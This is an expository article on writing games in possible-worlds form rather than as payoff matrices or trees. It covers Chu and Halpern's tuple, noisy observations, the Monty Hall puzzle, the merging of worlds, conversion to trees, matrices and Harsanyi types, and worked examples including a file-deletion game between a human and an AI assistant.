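# Describing games by possible worlds, observations and payoffs instead of payoff matrices

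## Payoff matrices, game trees and games described by possible worlds

In game theory, a game is a mathematical model of a situation in which several agents act and what each one gets depends partly on what the others do. Chess, poker, auctions, arms races and price wars can all be modelled as games. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory*, remark that "interactive decision theory" would be a more fitting name for the field. Specifying a game means stating who the agents are (most textbooks call them players), which actions each can take, when each one moves and what they know at that point, and how much each agent values every possible result, expressed as a number called the payoff. Predicting or recommending how the agents will play is a separate step.

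A game is usually written as a table of payoffs or a tree of moves. A third way suits games in which agents see different parts of a hidden state and then each act once. It specifies the possible states of the world, the probability of each, what each agent sees in each state, and everyone's payoffs given the state and the actions. Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern described games this way in 2001. The method has no settled name, but "possible-worlds form" describes it well enough.

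### The payoff matrix and the game tree

The Prisoner's Dilemma fits in a small table. Police hold two suspects, each of whom can stay quiet or inform on the other ("fink"). *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) assigns the payoffs below to the four outcomes. Agent 1 chooses the row, agent 2 chooses the column, and agent 1's payoff comes first.

| | Quiet | Fink |
|---|---|---|
| **Quiet** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
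| **Fink** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a payoff matrix, which textbooks also call the normal form or strategic form. The rows and columns are strategies. Here a strategy is just an action, but in a game where an agent learns something before acting, a strategy is a plan for what to do given each thing the agent might learn.

The table is enough to define two standards for judging a joint strategy, which consists of one strategy for each agent. A joint strategy is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. It is *Pareto optimal* if no other joint strategy would give some agent more without giving another less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to fink, since an agent who stays quiet would gain by finking. This equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, because both agents would be better off if both stayed quiet.

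A game tree, or extensive form, shows the order of moves and what agents know when they move, which a payoff matrix leaves out. Each node is a point where someone has to move, each branch is an action, and each endpoint has a list of payoffs. The tree represents an agent's ignorance with an *information set*, a group of nodes that the agent who moves there cannot tell apart.

Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, gives the example of a professor who prints an exam on white and pink paper so that neighbours have different colours. A student who has not studied must decide whether to copy without knowing whether the two versions differ. The game tree has one node for the student after "identical" and another after "different", and a ring around both shows that the student cannot tell which node they are at. Any strategy must therefore prescribe the same action at both. Game trees represent chance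 events as moves by a fictitious agent, Nature, that picks branches with fixed probabilities and receives no payoff.

### One hidden fact, written both ways

Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 13*, describe a dispute in which each of two agents can fight or yield. Agent 2 is either strong or weak. Agent 2 knows which, and agent 1 does not. Suppose that the chance of "strong" is 1/4. The payoffs depend on the hidden state:

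| | Strong: 2 fights | Strong: 2 yields | Weak: 2 fights | Weak: 2 yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 fights** | −1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| **1 yields** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is not yet the payoff matrix of the game, because agent 2 can act differently in the two halves of the table. It has four strategies: always fight, fight only if strong, fight only if weak, and never fight. Agent 1 sees nothing, so it must act the same way in both halves and has only two strategies.

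Say that agent 1 fights and agent 2 fights only if strong. Then the payoffs are −1, 1 with probability 1/4 and 1, 0 with probability 3/4. To fill the cell one takes the average, weighting each payoff by its probability. Agent 1 gets 1/4 × (−1) + 3/4 × 1 = 1/2, and agent 2 gets 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4. Such an average is an *expected payoff*. The same sum for all eight joint strategies gives the matrix:

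| | Always fight | Fight only if strong | Fight only if weak | Never fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 1/2, −1/2 | 1/2, 1/4 | 1, −3/4 | 1, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 1 | 0, 1/4 | 0, 3/4 | 0, 0 |

This matrix is sufficient for finding an equilibrium. In every column, agent 1 gets more by fighting. If agent 1 fights, agent 2 does best to fight only if strong. These two strategies form the only Nash equilibrium.

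But the entries no longer show the two states. An entry of 1/2 could be the expected payoff of a gamble between −1 and 1, or a certain payoff of 1/2. Without the column labels, the matrix doesn't show that agent 2 observed anything or that there was a hidden state. A game with no uncertainty, in which agent 2 chooses one of four buttons and the payoffs are these eight pairs, has the same matrix.

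Bonanno points out that if payoffs only rank results, 10 and 5 carry the same information as 100 and −25, so their average means nothing. Expected payoffs make sense only if the numbers also reflect how the agent ranks gambles, so that it prefers whichever gamble has the higher average payoff. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions on an agent's preferences under which such numbers exist.

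The tree of the dispute preserves more information than the matrix does. Nature moves first, choosing "strong" or "weak". Agent 1 moves next, at two nodes in one information set. Agent 2 moves last, at four nodes that fall into two information sets, one for each strength, because agent 2 sees its own strength but not agent 1's move. The tree therefore records which situations each agent cannot tell apart, but not why. In *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, Halpern complains that a tree leaves it unclear where the knowledge comes from, and asks what entitles a modeller to draw an ellipse around two nodes. Halpern is mainly concerned there with agents who forget, which cannot happen when everyone moves only once. The same remedy still applies here, which is to write down what information each agent has and derive the information sets from that.

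### The definition

Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, define a game with $n$ agents as a tuple, that is, an ordered list:

$$(W, A_1, \ldots, A_n, O_1, \ldots, O_n, \Pr, \mathrm{OBS}, \mathrm{PAY})$$

- $W$ is the set of possible worlds. In the dispute it has two members, strong and weak.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. Both agents in the dispute can fight or yield.
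- $O_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ might make. For agent 2 these are "strong" and "weak". For agent 1 there is a single blank observation.
- $\Pr$ is a probability distribution on $W$, the prior. It gives 1/4 to strong and 3/4 to weak.
- $\mathrm{OBS}(w, i)$ is the observation, a member of $O_i$, that agent $i$ makes in world $w$.
- $\mathrm{PAY}(w, (a_1, \ldots, a_n))$ is a list of $n$ real numbers, one payoff per agent, for the case where the world is $w$ and the agents take the joint action $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$. For instance, $\mathrm{PAY}(\text{strong}, (\text{fight}, \text{fight})) = (-1, 1)$.

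(The paper has "$2n + 3$-tuple", but the list has $2n + 4$ entries.)

A world in $W$ settles everything that affects an observation or a payoff except the actions, which are left for the agents to choose. In the state-space models that Robert Aumann brought into economics in 1976, by contrast, a state is a complete description that includes what the agents believe and do. Halpern traces these models to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's work on knowledge.

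A *strategy* for agent $i$ is a function $S_i$ from $O_i$ to $A_i$: for each thing the agent might see, it gives one action. Two worlds that look the same to an agent therefore always get the same action from it, which is the job that the ring around the nodes did in the tree. A joint strategy $\vec{S} = (S_1, \ldots, S_n)$ has the expected payoff

$$\mathbf{E}^{\mathrm{PAY}}(\vec{S}) = \sum_{w \in W} \Pr(w) \cdot \mathrm{PAY}\bigl(w, (S_1(\mathrm{OBS}(w,1)), \ldots, S_n(\mathrm{OBS}(w,n)))\bigr).$$

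In world $w$, agent $i$ sees $\mathrm{OBS}(w,i)$, and its strategy maps that observation to an action. The world and the $n$ actions determine the list of payoffs, and the formula averages these lists over all worlds, weighting each by $\Pr(w)$. When agent 1 fights and agent 2 fights only if strong, the sum is 1/4 × (−1, 1) + 3/4 × (1, 0) = (1/2, 1/4), as before. Each cell of the matrix contains this sum for one joint strategy, but not the separate terms.

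These strategies are *deterministic*, since the observation fixes the action. A *randomized* strategy gives a probability for each action. Randomizing matters when interests conflict, as in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. No deterministic joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium in this game, because the loser would always want to switch. If both play each side with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy. As Osborne recounts, John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has an equilibrium in randomized strategies.

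Chu and Halpern assume that the tuple is *common knowledge* among the agents, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The actual world need not be common knowledge. In the dispute, agent 1 does not know whether agent 2 is strong, but does know the odds and that agent 2 can tell. Battigalli and colleagues distinguish games like poker, where players hold different cards but everybody knows the rules, from situations of "incomplete information", where the rules or the players' preferences are not common knowledge. Because the tuple is assumed to be common knowledge, the possible-worlds form, taken literally, belongs with games like poker.

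The paper singles out games with *common payoffs*, in which every list that $\mathrm{PAY}$ returns has the form $(b, \ldots, b)$, so all agents always get the same payoff. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a game can have a joint strategy that is both Pareto optimal and a Nash equilibrium. Any joint strategy with the highest expected payoff is both, because no change could make anyone better off. Randomizing cannot beat the best deterministic joint strategy, because an average of deterministic payoffs is never larger than the largest of them. However, a Nash equilibrium need not have the highest expected payoff. In one of Osborne's examples, two players each choose B or C and receive 1 each if both choose B, 2 each if both choose C, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, although both players would get more if both chose C.

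### Free Flight and the theory of teams

Chu and Halpern were interested in common payoffs. In distributed computing, where many machines work on one task, a designer often writes the program for every agent, so the agents can be treated as sharing the designer's goal. Strategic rivalry then hardly matters, and the difficulty is coordinating agents that observe different things.

The paper's example is Free Flight, a US Federal Aviation Administration plan to let pilots choose their own routes, where practical, instead of following assigned ones. A pilot's best route depends on what the other pilots do and on conditions such as wind speed, which Chu and Halpern treat as a move by Nature. In the extreme case, pilots who fly for the same airline might all take the airline's payoff as their own. The paper uses Free Flight only as motivation. It doesn't model an airspace, and it ends by leaving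 open whether such problems can reasonably be represented as games that can be solved in practice. Its main result is a proof that finding the best joint strategy is NP-complete, a standard mark of computational difficulty.

Chu and Halpern call their notation "somewhat nonstandard", though natural for their purpose. The symbols are nonstandard, but the parts they stand for are much older. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), the economist Jacob Marschak began to study organizations through a deliberately simple case, the team, whose members share one goal but act on different information. Marschak and Roy Radner developed the idea at length in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. Varaiya's survey *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* (1972) sets out the static version of the model, in which everyone acts once. This version matches Chu and Halpern's tuple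 almost part for part, as does the "Bayesian game", which economists use for asymmetric information and which dates back to John Harsanyi's work of 1967–68.

| Possible-worlds form | Static team (Varaiya) | Bayesian game (Osborne and Rubinstein) |
|---|---|---|
| worlds | states of the world | states |
| actions | decisions | actions |
| observations | observations | signals |
| observation function | information structure | signal functions |
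| one prior | one common subjective probability | a prior for each player |
| strategy | decision rule | plan contingent on the signal |
| a payoff for each agent | one utility for the whole team | preferences for each player |

Varaiya's formula for the team's expected utility is the sum above, with a single number in place of Chu and Halpern's list of $n$. Varaiya leaves agents with different preferences to game theory, so the tuple generalizes a team by letting the agents' payoffs differ, and a game with common payoffs is a team. Varaiya calls a decision rule "person-by-person satisfactory" if no member could raise the team's expected utility by changing only its own part, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium when payoffs are common. Team theory had seen little use when Varaiya wrote. Varaiya found only two applied papers that others consistently cited, one on airline reservations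 and one on a sales organization.

The Bayesian game differs in the row for the prior because Osborne and Rubinstein's definition lets each player start from a different probability distribution over the states. Harsanyi assumed the same distribution for all players, arguing that differences in what they know should come from the mechanism that gives them information and not from their initial beliefs. Chu and Halpern's tuple likewise has one $\Pr$ for all players, and all differences in knowledge come from $\mathrm{OBS}$.

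## Writing down the worlds, the prior, the observations and the payoffs

To put a situation into possible-worlds form, a modeller names the agents and their actions, lists the worlds, records what each agent sees in each world, assigns the prior and fills in the payoffs. In the later steps, the modeller often finds that the list of worlds was too coarse and has to split some of them.

### The File Deletion Game

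In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study whether an AI assistant will let a human switch it off when each may know something the other does not. In one of their examples, the File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files from a computer that runs either version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant gets code for the job from another program. This code is either legacy, and works only on version 1.0, or modern, and works only on version 2.0. The human knows the version, and the assistant knows the type of code.

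The assistant has three actions: run the code, ask the human whether to run it, or stop, which means shutting down without running it. The human has two, allow and refuse, which matter only if the assistant asks.

In the tuple, an agent has the same set of actions in every world, although a real agent may lack an action in some worlds. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, keeps such an action in the set and, in the worlds where the agent lacks it, gives it a payoff so low that the agent would never choose it. This is safe if the agent can tell when the action is missing. If the agent can't tell, as when it might try a door without knowing that it is locked, the payoff should be that of a failed attempt.

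Sometimes a different description of the actions avoids the problem. Harsanyi imagines an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has. If the enemy's actions are "fire 100 guns", "fire 200 guns" and so on, the army does not know which of them the enemy can take. If the actions are instead "fire half the guns" and "fire all the guns", the enemy can always take them, and the unknown number of guns affects only the damage.

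### What belongs in a world

The next step is to list the facts, other than the agents' actions, that affect what anyone sees or gets. In the File Deletion Game these are the version and the type of code, which combine into four worlds:

| World | Prior | Human sees | Assistant sees | Payoff if the code runs | Payoff if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, legacy | 1/4 | 1.0 | legacy | +3 | 0 |
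| 1.0, modern | 1/4 | 1.0 | modern | −5 | 0 |
| 2.0, legacy | 1/4 | 2.0 | legacy | −1 | 0 |
| 2.0, modern | 1/4 | 2.0 | modern | +5 | 0 |

Modern code crashes a computer that runs version 1.0, so its payoff there is −5. Legacy code on version 2.0 fails without doing damage, but the files stay where they are. Compatible code is worth more on version 2.0 because that version is faster. Both agents receive the same payoff, so this is a common-payoff game.

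The prior of 1/4 for each world comes from two even chances, assumed to be independent. If the program that wrote the code had some information about the version, the two worlds in which code and version match should each have a prior above 1/4.

Each world must be specific enough for the modeller to write down one observation for each agent and one list of payoffs for each joint action. If, for example, what the assistant sees in a world depends on a detail the world leaves unspecified, the world is too coarse, and the modeller should split it according to that detail.

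The exception is an answer that depends on what an agent does. Worlds do not include actions because the prior gives every world a probability before anyone has chosen a strategy. If a world included "the assistant runs the code", the prior would have to give a probability to something that the assistant's strategy is supposed to decide. Harsanyi likewise has players assign probabilities only to unknowns that do not depend on their own choices.

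An agent's state of knowledge can be part of a world. Harsanyi describes two firms that compete on price. Each knows its own costs but is unsure of the other's costs and of how much the other has found out about it. In his model, two chance events fix the firms' costs and finances, and two more fix how much each firm learns about its rival. Two worlds can therefore have the same costs and differ only in how well informed firm 1 is.

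### Why the human needs no entry for being asked

The code runs under three of the six joint actions, written with the assistant's action first: (run, allow), (run, refuse) and (ask, allow). Under the other three, everyone gets 0.

The human moves after the assistant, and only if the assistant asks. A strategy for the human has just two entries, one for each version, such as "refuse on 1.0, allow on 2.0". Each entry gives the human's choice if the assistant asks. When the assistant runs the code or stops, the payoff is the same for allow and refuse, so the strategy doesn't need a separate entry for not being asked.

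The human can still learn something from being asked. If the assistant asks only when the code is modern, a human who gets the question can infer that the code is modern. The expected payoff accounts for this inference, because the human's entries affect the sum only in worlds where the assistant asks. An entry that gives a high expected payoff is therefore a good response to being asked.

This depends on the assistant having only one question it can ask. If it could choose between two, the human might want to answer them differently, and what the human sees would depend on the assistant's action as well as on the world. $\mathrm{OBS}(w, i)$ cannot represent that. The modeller could handle this by making each of the human's actions a pair of answers, one for each question, but the human would then have four actions instead of two. Garber and colleagues define their games as sequential but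 note that they can be written as simultaneous. They add that the order of moves could still be useful for studying suboptimal strategies.

### Turning noise into worlds

In the File Deletion Game, both agents see a fact without error. But a sensor, a medical test or a witness may give different reports in the same circumstances, and $\mathrm{OBS}(w, i)$ can return only one observation per world. The solution is to make the report part of the world.

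Suppose that the state of some machine is good or bad with probability 1/2 each. Agent 1 has a sensor that is right 90% of the time, agent 2 has one that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A world now consists of the state and both readings, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. The probability of each is the probability of the state times the probability of those readings in that state:

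| Readings | Probability if the state is good | Probability if the state is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1/2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Only agent 1's right | 1/2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Only agent 2's right | 1/2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Both wrong | 1/2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each column adds up to 1/2. The observation function returns the agent's own reading from the world, and all the randomness is now in the prior.

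Green and Stokey (1978), in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*, give this conversion for a single decision maker. With several agents it becomes

$$\Pr(s, o_1, \ldots, o_n) = P_0(s) \cdot P(o_1, \ldots, o_n \mid s),$$

where $P_0(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $P(o_1, \ldots, o_n \mid s)$ is the probability that the agents make these observations in that state. Economists treat the step as routine. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) has a footnote that states can always be redefined to include the signals. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) uses a definition in which the state need not settle the signals, and notes that it translates into Osborne and Rubinstein's definition and back.

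Noise can also come from somebody who is not an agent in the game but decides what an agent gets to see. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. It is tempting to list three worlds, one for each place the car could be. But if the car is behind door 1, the host can open either door 2 or door 3, so the contestant's observation is not a function of the car's position. That world has to be split. If the host picks at random in that case, the worlds are:

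- car behind 1, host opens 2: probability 1/6
- car behind 1, host opens 3: probability 1/6
- car behind 2, host opens 3: probability 1/3
- car behind 3, host opens 2: probability 1/3

A contestant who sees door 3 open is in the second or third of these worlds. The car is behind door 2 with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so the contestant should switch. With only three worlds, ruling out door 3 would leave doors 1 and 2 equally likely. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, call the small set of worlds the "naive space" and the enlarged one the "sophisticated space", and show that the naive space gives right answers only under rather special conditions. The modeller must use the larger space because $\mathrm{OBS}$ must be a function, and in the smaller space it has no single value when the car is behind door 1.

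The error also shows up in long-run frequencies. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which a player learns only that a die roll is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the reporter tosses a coin to choose between the two sets when the roll is 3 or 4, then a third of the rolls reported as {1, 2, 3, 4} are 1s and only a sixth are 3s. It would therefore be wrong to give each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4 after that report.

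Enlarging the worlds can require probabilities that the story doesn't give, as Grünwald and Halpern point out. The usual telling of the Monty Hall puzzle doesn't say how the host chooses when both of the doors he could open hide goats. If he always opened door 3 in that case, seeing door 3 open would leave even odds between the two closed doors. The larger space can also be very large. If each world records which of 100 people have a disease, there are $2^{100}$ worlds, and including noisy test results adds more.

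### Accurate sensors can have different priors

The eight probabilities for the machine depend on three facts: one sensor is right 90% of the time, the other is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Without independence, the prior is not determined.

One way to see this is to generate all the noise from a single random number $x$ between 0 and 1, an approach that *Selling supplemental information* (2025) takes over from Gentzkow and Kamenica. Say that agent 1's sensor is wrong whenever $x$ is below 0.1. Agent 2's sensor has to be wrong on a part of the interval with total length 0.2, but it can be any part. If it is wrong below 0.2, every error by agent 1's sensor comes with an error by agent 2's. If it is wrong above 0.8, the two are never wrong together. Independence lies in between, with an overlap of 0.02. The probabilities below are for the good state, and those for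 the bad state are the same:

| | Both right | Only 1 right | Only 2 right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Errors overlap fully | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Never wrong together | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

In every row, agent 1's sensor is right 90% of the time and agent 2's is right 80% of the time. But if one agent reads "good", the probability that the other did too is 74% in the first row, 90% in the second and 70% in the third. This difference matters in any game where the agents need to coordinate. If agent 1 reads "good" and agent 2 reads "bad", the state is good with probability 9/13, or about 69%, when errors are independent, and certainly good when errors overlap fully.

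A wrong guess about correlation can hurt even a single decision maker. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) gives the example of a health agency deciding which patients should get a new Covid treatment. Patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treatment is worth 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases, but no study has recorded both symptoms together. If the agency treats exactly those who cough, the expected payoff is 1/2 × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5, whatever the correlation between the symptoms.

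If the agency instead assumes that the symptoms are independent given the disease, the best rule is to treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough, and its expected payoff under that assumption is 8.75. But the two studies are also consistent with a population in which all Covid patients without a cough have a fever, and all flu patients without a fever have no cough. In that population, the same rule has an expected payoff of only 7.5. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that with two states and two actions, using the best single source and ignoring the others gives the highest guaranteed payoff. Their method considers every joint distribution that fits the known accuracies, whereas the possible-worlds form allows only one. A modeller who lacks data on the correlation should therefore at least try several priors and see whether the conclusions change.

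Independence is not a safe default either. *The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) distinguishes noisy measurements of an outcome from signals that report some attributes of the world, as when a buyer judges a car's value by its age and mileage. Modellers usually take noisy measurements to be independent given the outcome, but signals that report different attributes almost never are.

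In the File Deletion Game, the version and the type of code are independent. Either fact alone leaves even odds on whether the code will work, but the two together determine whether it will. A modeller who listed only the states "works" and "doesn't work" and gave the human and the assistant independent sensors of 50% accuracy would conclude that their combined information was useless.

### Merging worlds

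Splitting can produce more worlds than necessary. If every agent observes the same thing in two worlds, the modeller can merge them by adding their probabilities and averaging their payoffs, weighted by each world's probability.

To prove this, let $w$ and $w'$ have probabilities $p$ and $p'$, not both zero, with $\mathrm{OBS}(w,i) = \mathrm{OBS}(w',i)$ for every agent $i$. Replace them by a world $w^*$ with the same observations, probability $p + p'$ and payoffs

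$$\mathrm{PAY}(w^*, a) = \frac{p \cdot \mathrm{PAY}(w,a) + p' \cdot \mathrm{PAY}(w',a)}{p + p'}.$$

Under any deterministic joint strategy, each agent sees the same thing in $w$ and $w'$, so each acts the same way in both, and the joint action is the same $a$. The two worlds together contribute $p \cdot \mathrm{PAY}(w,a) + p' \cdot \mathrm{PAY}(w',a)$ to the expected payoff. The merged world contributes $(p + p') \cdot \mathrm{PAY}(w^*,a)$, which is the same amount. Every deterministic joint strategy therefore keeps its expected payoff, and so does every randomized one, since its expected payoff is an average of deterministic ones. The Nash equilibria and optimal joint strategies therefore stay the same.

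If the modeller keeps merging, at most one world remains for each observation profile, which is a list of what each agent sees. Every game in possible-worlds form therefore reduces to a probability distribution over observation profiles and a payoff for each profile and joint action. The eight worlds of the machine with independent sensors become four. Both agents read "good" with probability 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37, both read "bad" with probability 0.37, and each of the two ways of disagreeing has probability 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Harsanyi used the same operation in 1967 to remove facts that no player knows, replacing payoffs with their expected values and dropping those facts from the probability distribution.

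The File Deletion Game has no two worlds to merge, since each has its own pair of observations. But suppose that the assistant misreads the type of code 10% of the time, whatever the version. Each of the four worlds splits in two, with probability 0.225 for a correct reading and 0.025 for a wrong one. When the human sees 1.0 and the assistant reads "legacy", the code is really legacy with probability 0.9 and modern with probability 0.1, so running it is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−5) = 2.2. The same calculation for the other pairs gives four merged worlds of probability 1/4 each:

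| | Assistant reads "legacy" | Assistant reads "modern" |
|---|---|---|
| **Human sees 1.0** | 2.2 | −4.2 |
| **Human sees 2.0** | −0.4 | 4.4 |

The noise has pulled the payoffs closer together. If the assistant always runs the code, the expected payoff is still 1/2, as in the original game, because that strategy ignores the reading.

The reduced form is enough for comparing strategies, but it no longer contains the chance that the computer crashes, and it holds only for what the agents currently observe. To work out what a more reliable check of the code would be worth, the modeller has to go back to the unmerged worlds.

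### Equal payoffs are not enough

It is a mistake to merge two worlds with equal payoffs when some agent observes different things in them. Suppose that compatible code were worth +5 on both versions. Then (1.0, legacy) and (2.0, modern) would have the same payoffs for every joint action. Merging them into a single world, "compatible", would require choosing what the agents observe there. If the human sees "1.0", the game no longer includes the case where the human runs version 2.0 with compatible code. If both agents see a new observation, "compatible", they know that the code works, which neither could have known before the merge. They would then run the code only in that world, for an expected payoff of 1/2 × 5 = 2.5, while the highest expected payoff in the correct game is 2.25.

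The mistake is harder to spot when an observation doesn't affect payoffs. Two drivers reach a crossing. A driver who goes alone gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go they get −1 each. A traffic light is green for one driver and red for the other, with equal probability. These two possible worlds have identical payoffs. If each driver goes on green and waits on red, neither can gain by switching, and each has an expected payoff of 1/2.

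Merging the worlds removes the light, so the drivers can no longer take turns. In the remaining equilibria, either one driver always goes and the other always waits, or each driver goes with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 0. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) removes such coordinating signals from its description of what players know, but uses an equilibrium concept that restores the coordination. With ordinary Nash equilibrium, the worlds have to include the light for the drivers to take turns.

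### Common mistakes

A good check on a finished description is to pick a simple joint strategy, work out its expected payoff directly from the story, and compare the result with the formula. Other mistakes have symptoms of their own:

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A world includes an agent's action | The prior changes when that agent changes strategy |
| A world leaves out noise, or somebody's choice of what to reveal | An entry for an observation needs the word "usually" |
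| A world leaves out a fact that affects payoffs | Two people who fill in the payoffs from the same description get different numbers |
| An observation has different labels in worlds that look the same to the agent | A strategy can respond to something the agent doesn't know |
| The prior rests only on each sensor's accuracy | Several priors fit the stated facts and give different expected payoffs |
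| The modeller merged worlds by payoff alone | No single observation is right for the merged world, or a strategy that was available has disappeared |
| The modeller averaged payoffs without weighting by probability | Some joint strategy has a different expected payoff after the merger |

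## Converting the description into a tree, a matrix or player types

Most theorems and software in game theory work with game trees, payoff matrices or Bayesian games. A game in possible-worlds form can be converted mechanically into any of these. The tree is about as large as the original description, but the matrix can be vastly larger.

### The tree

The tree starts with a move by Nature that has one branch for each world $w$, with probability $\Pr(w)$. After every branch, agent 1 chooses from $A_1$, then agent 2 from $A_2$, and so on. Each path ends with the payoffs $\mathrm{PAY}(w, a)$ for its world $w$ and actions $a$.

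The observation function determines the information sets. The worlds in which an agent makes the same observation form an *observation cell*. All of the agent's nodes that follow worlds in one cell go into one information set, whatever the other agents did earlier in the tree, so no agent sees another's action.

The number of endpoints, or leaves, is

$$|W| \cdot |A_1| \cdot |A_2| \cdots |A_n|,$$

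where the bars mean "the number of members of". This is also the number of payoff lists in $\mathrm{PAY}$, which is why Chu and Halpern call the tree essentially the same size as the description of the payoff function.

In the File Deletion Game, suppose that the assistant moves first. The assistant then has four nodes, one per world, and the human has twelve. The tree has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 leaves. Each of the assistant's two information sets has two nodes. Each of the human's has six, because "version 1.0" is compatible with two worlds, and the assistant has three actions in each. A tree drawn directly from the story, in which the human moves only when asked, would have 16 leaves. The recipe adds eight by also giving the human a choice after "run" and "stop", where it has no effect.

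The human could equally well move first, which would give the human four nodes and the assistant eight, with the same 24 payoffs at the end. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2024), in *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information*, draw Matching Pennies in both orders to show that a tree can suggest a difference that isn't there. By the usual definition, whoever moves first in the tree has perfect information and the other player does not, even though each player knows the same things in both trees. With a separate observation function, the arbitrary order of moves doesn't affect what each player knows.

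### The matrix

The matrix has one row or column for each strategy. Agent $i$ chooses one of $|A_i|$ actions for each of $|O_i|$ observations, so it has $|A_i|^{|O_i|}$ strategies.

The assistant in the File Deletion Game has 3² = 9 strategies and the human has 2² = 4. Each row below lists the assistant's action for legacy code and then its action for modern code. Each cell needs only one expected payoff because both players receive the same payoff.

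| Legacy, modern | Always allow | Allow on 1.0 only | Allow on 2.0 only | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run, run** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Run, ask** | 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| **Run, stop** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Ask, run** | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| **Ask, ask** | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ask, stop** | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| **Stop, run** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Stop, ask** | 0 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
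| **Stop, stop** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the 1.75 is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, because legacy code runs in both of its worlds and modern code runs only on version 2.0.

The matrix in this example has 36 entries, compared with 24 payoffs in the description, which is manageable. With 100 worlds and two agents, each with ten possible observations and two actions, $\mathrm{PAY}$ has 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 entries. But each agent has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, so the matrix has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, more than a million, each a sum over 100 worlds. One more possible observation for either agent would double the size of the matrix.

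Chu and Halpern use a family of such games to show that the conversion is exponential in general, but their printed example contains an error. It has $n^2$ worlds and two agents with $n$ observations and $n$ actions each, and they count $4n^2$ nodes in the tree and $2^n$ strategies for each agent. With $n$ actions there would be $n^4$ leaves and $n^n$ strategies. The printed totals fit two actions per agent, except that $4n^2$ is then the number of leaves, and the whole tree has $7n^2 + 1$ nodes. The game with 100 worlds is the corrected example with $n = 10$. Their conclusion holds either way, since $n^n$ also outgrows $n^4$ exponentially.

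The matrix is sometimes smaller than the description, because its size depends on the number of observations and not on the number of worlds. For example, if two agents have two actions each and observe nothing, a game with 1,000 worlds has 4,000 entries in $\mathrm{PAY}$ but four in its matrix.

A row of the matrix is a plan that an agent could choose before observing anything, whereas the agents in the description observe first and then act. This makes no difference to an agent that maximizes its expected payoff, because changing the plan's action for one observation affects the payoff only in the worlds where the agent makes that observation. The best plan therefore contains the best action for each observation, except perhaps for observations with probability zero. Harsanyi relies on this result but still advises care with the matrix, because some other ways of defining a game's solution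 give counterintuitive answers when applied to it.

### Harsanyi's types

Economists usually describe games with private information in terms of *types*. Harsanyi introduced types to deal with players who do not know each other's payoff functions, such as the two firms that are unsure of each other's costs. The price firm 1 should charge depends on what it believes about firm 2's payoffs, what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's payoffs, and so on without end. Modelling these beliefs directly takes a probability distribution over payoff functions, then a distribution over such distributions, and so on.

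Harsanyi replaces this infinite series with a single chance event at the start of the game, which gives each player a type. A type contains everything the player knows that is not known to all, including facts about its own payoffs and beliefs. Each player sees only its own type, but they all know the types' joint probability distribution and the payoffs for every combination of types and actions. The players are then uncertain only about each other's types. His *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* shows that the Nash equilibria of the new game correspond exactly to what he calls the Bayesian equilibria of the original.

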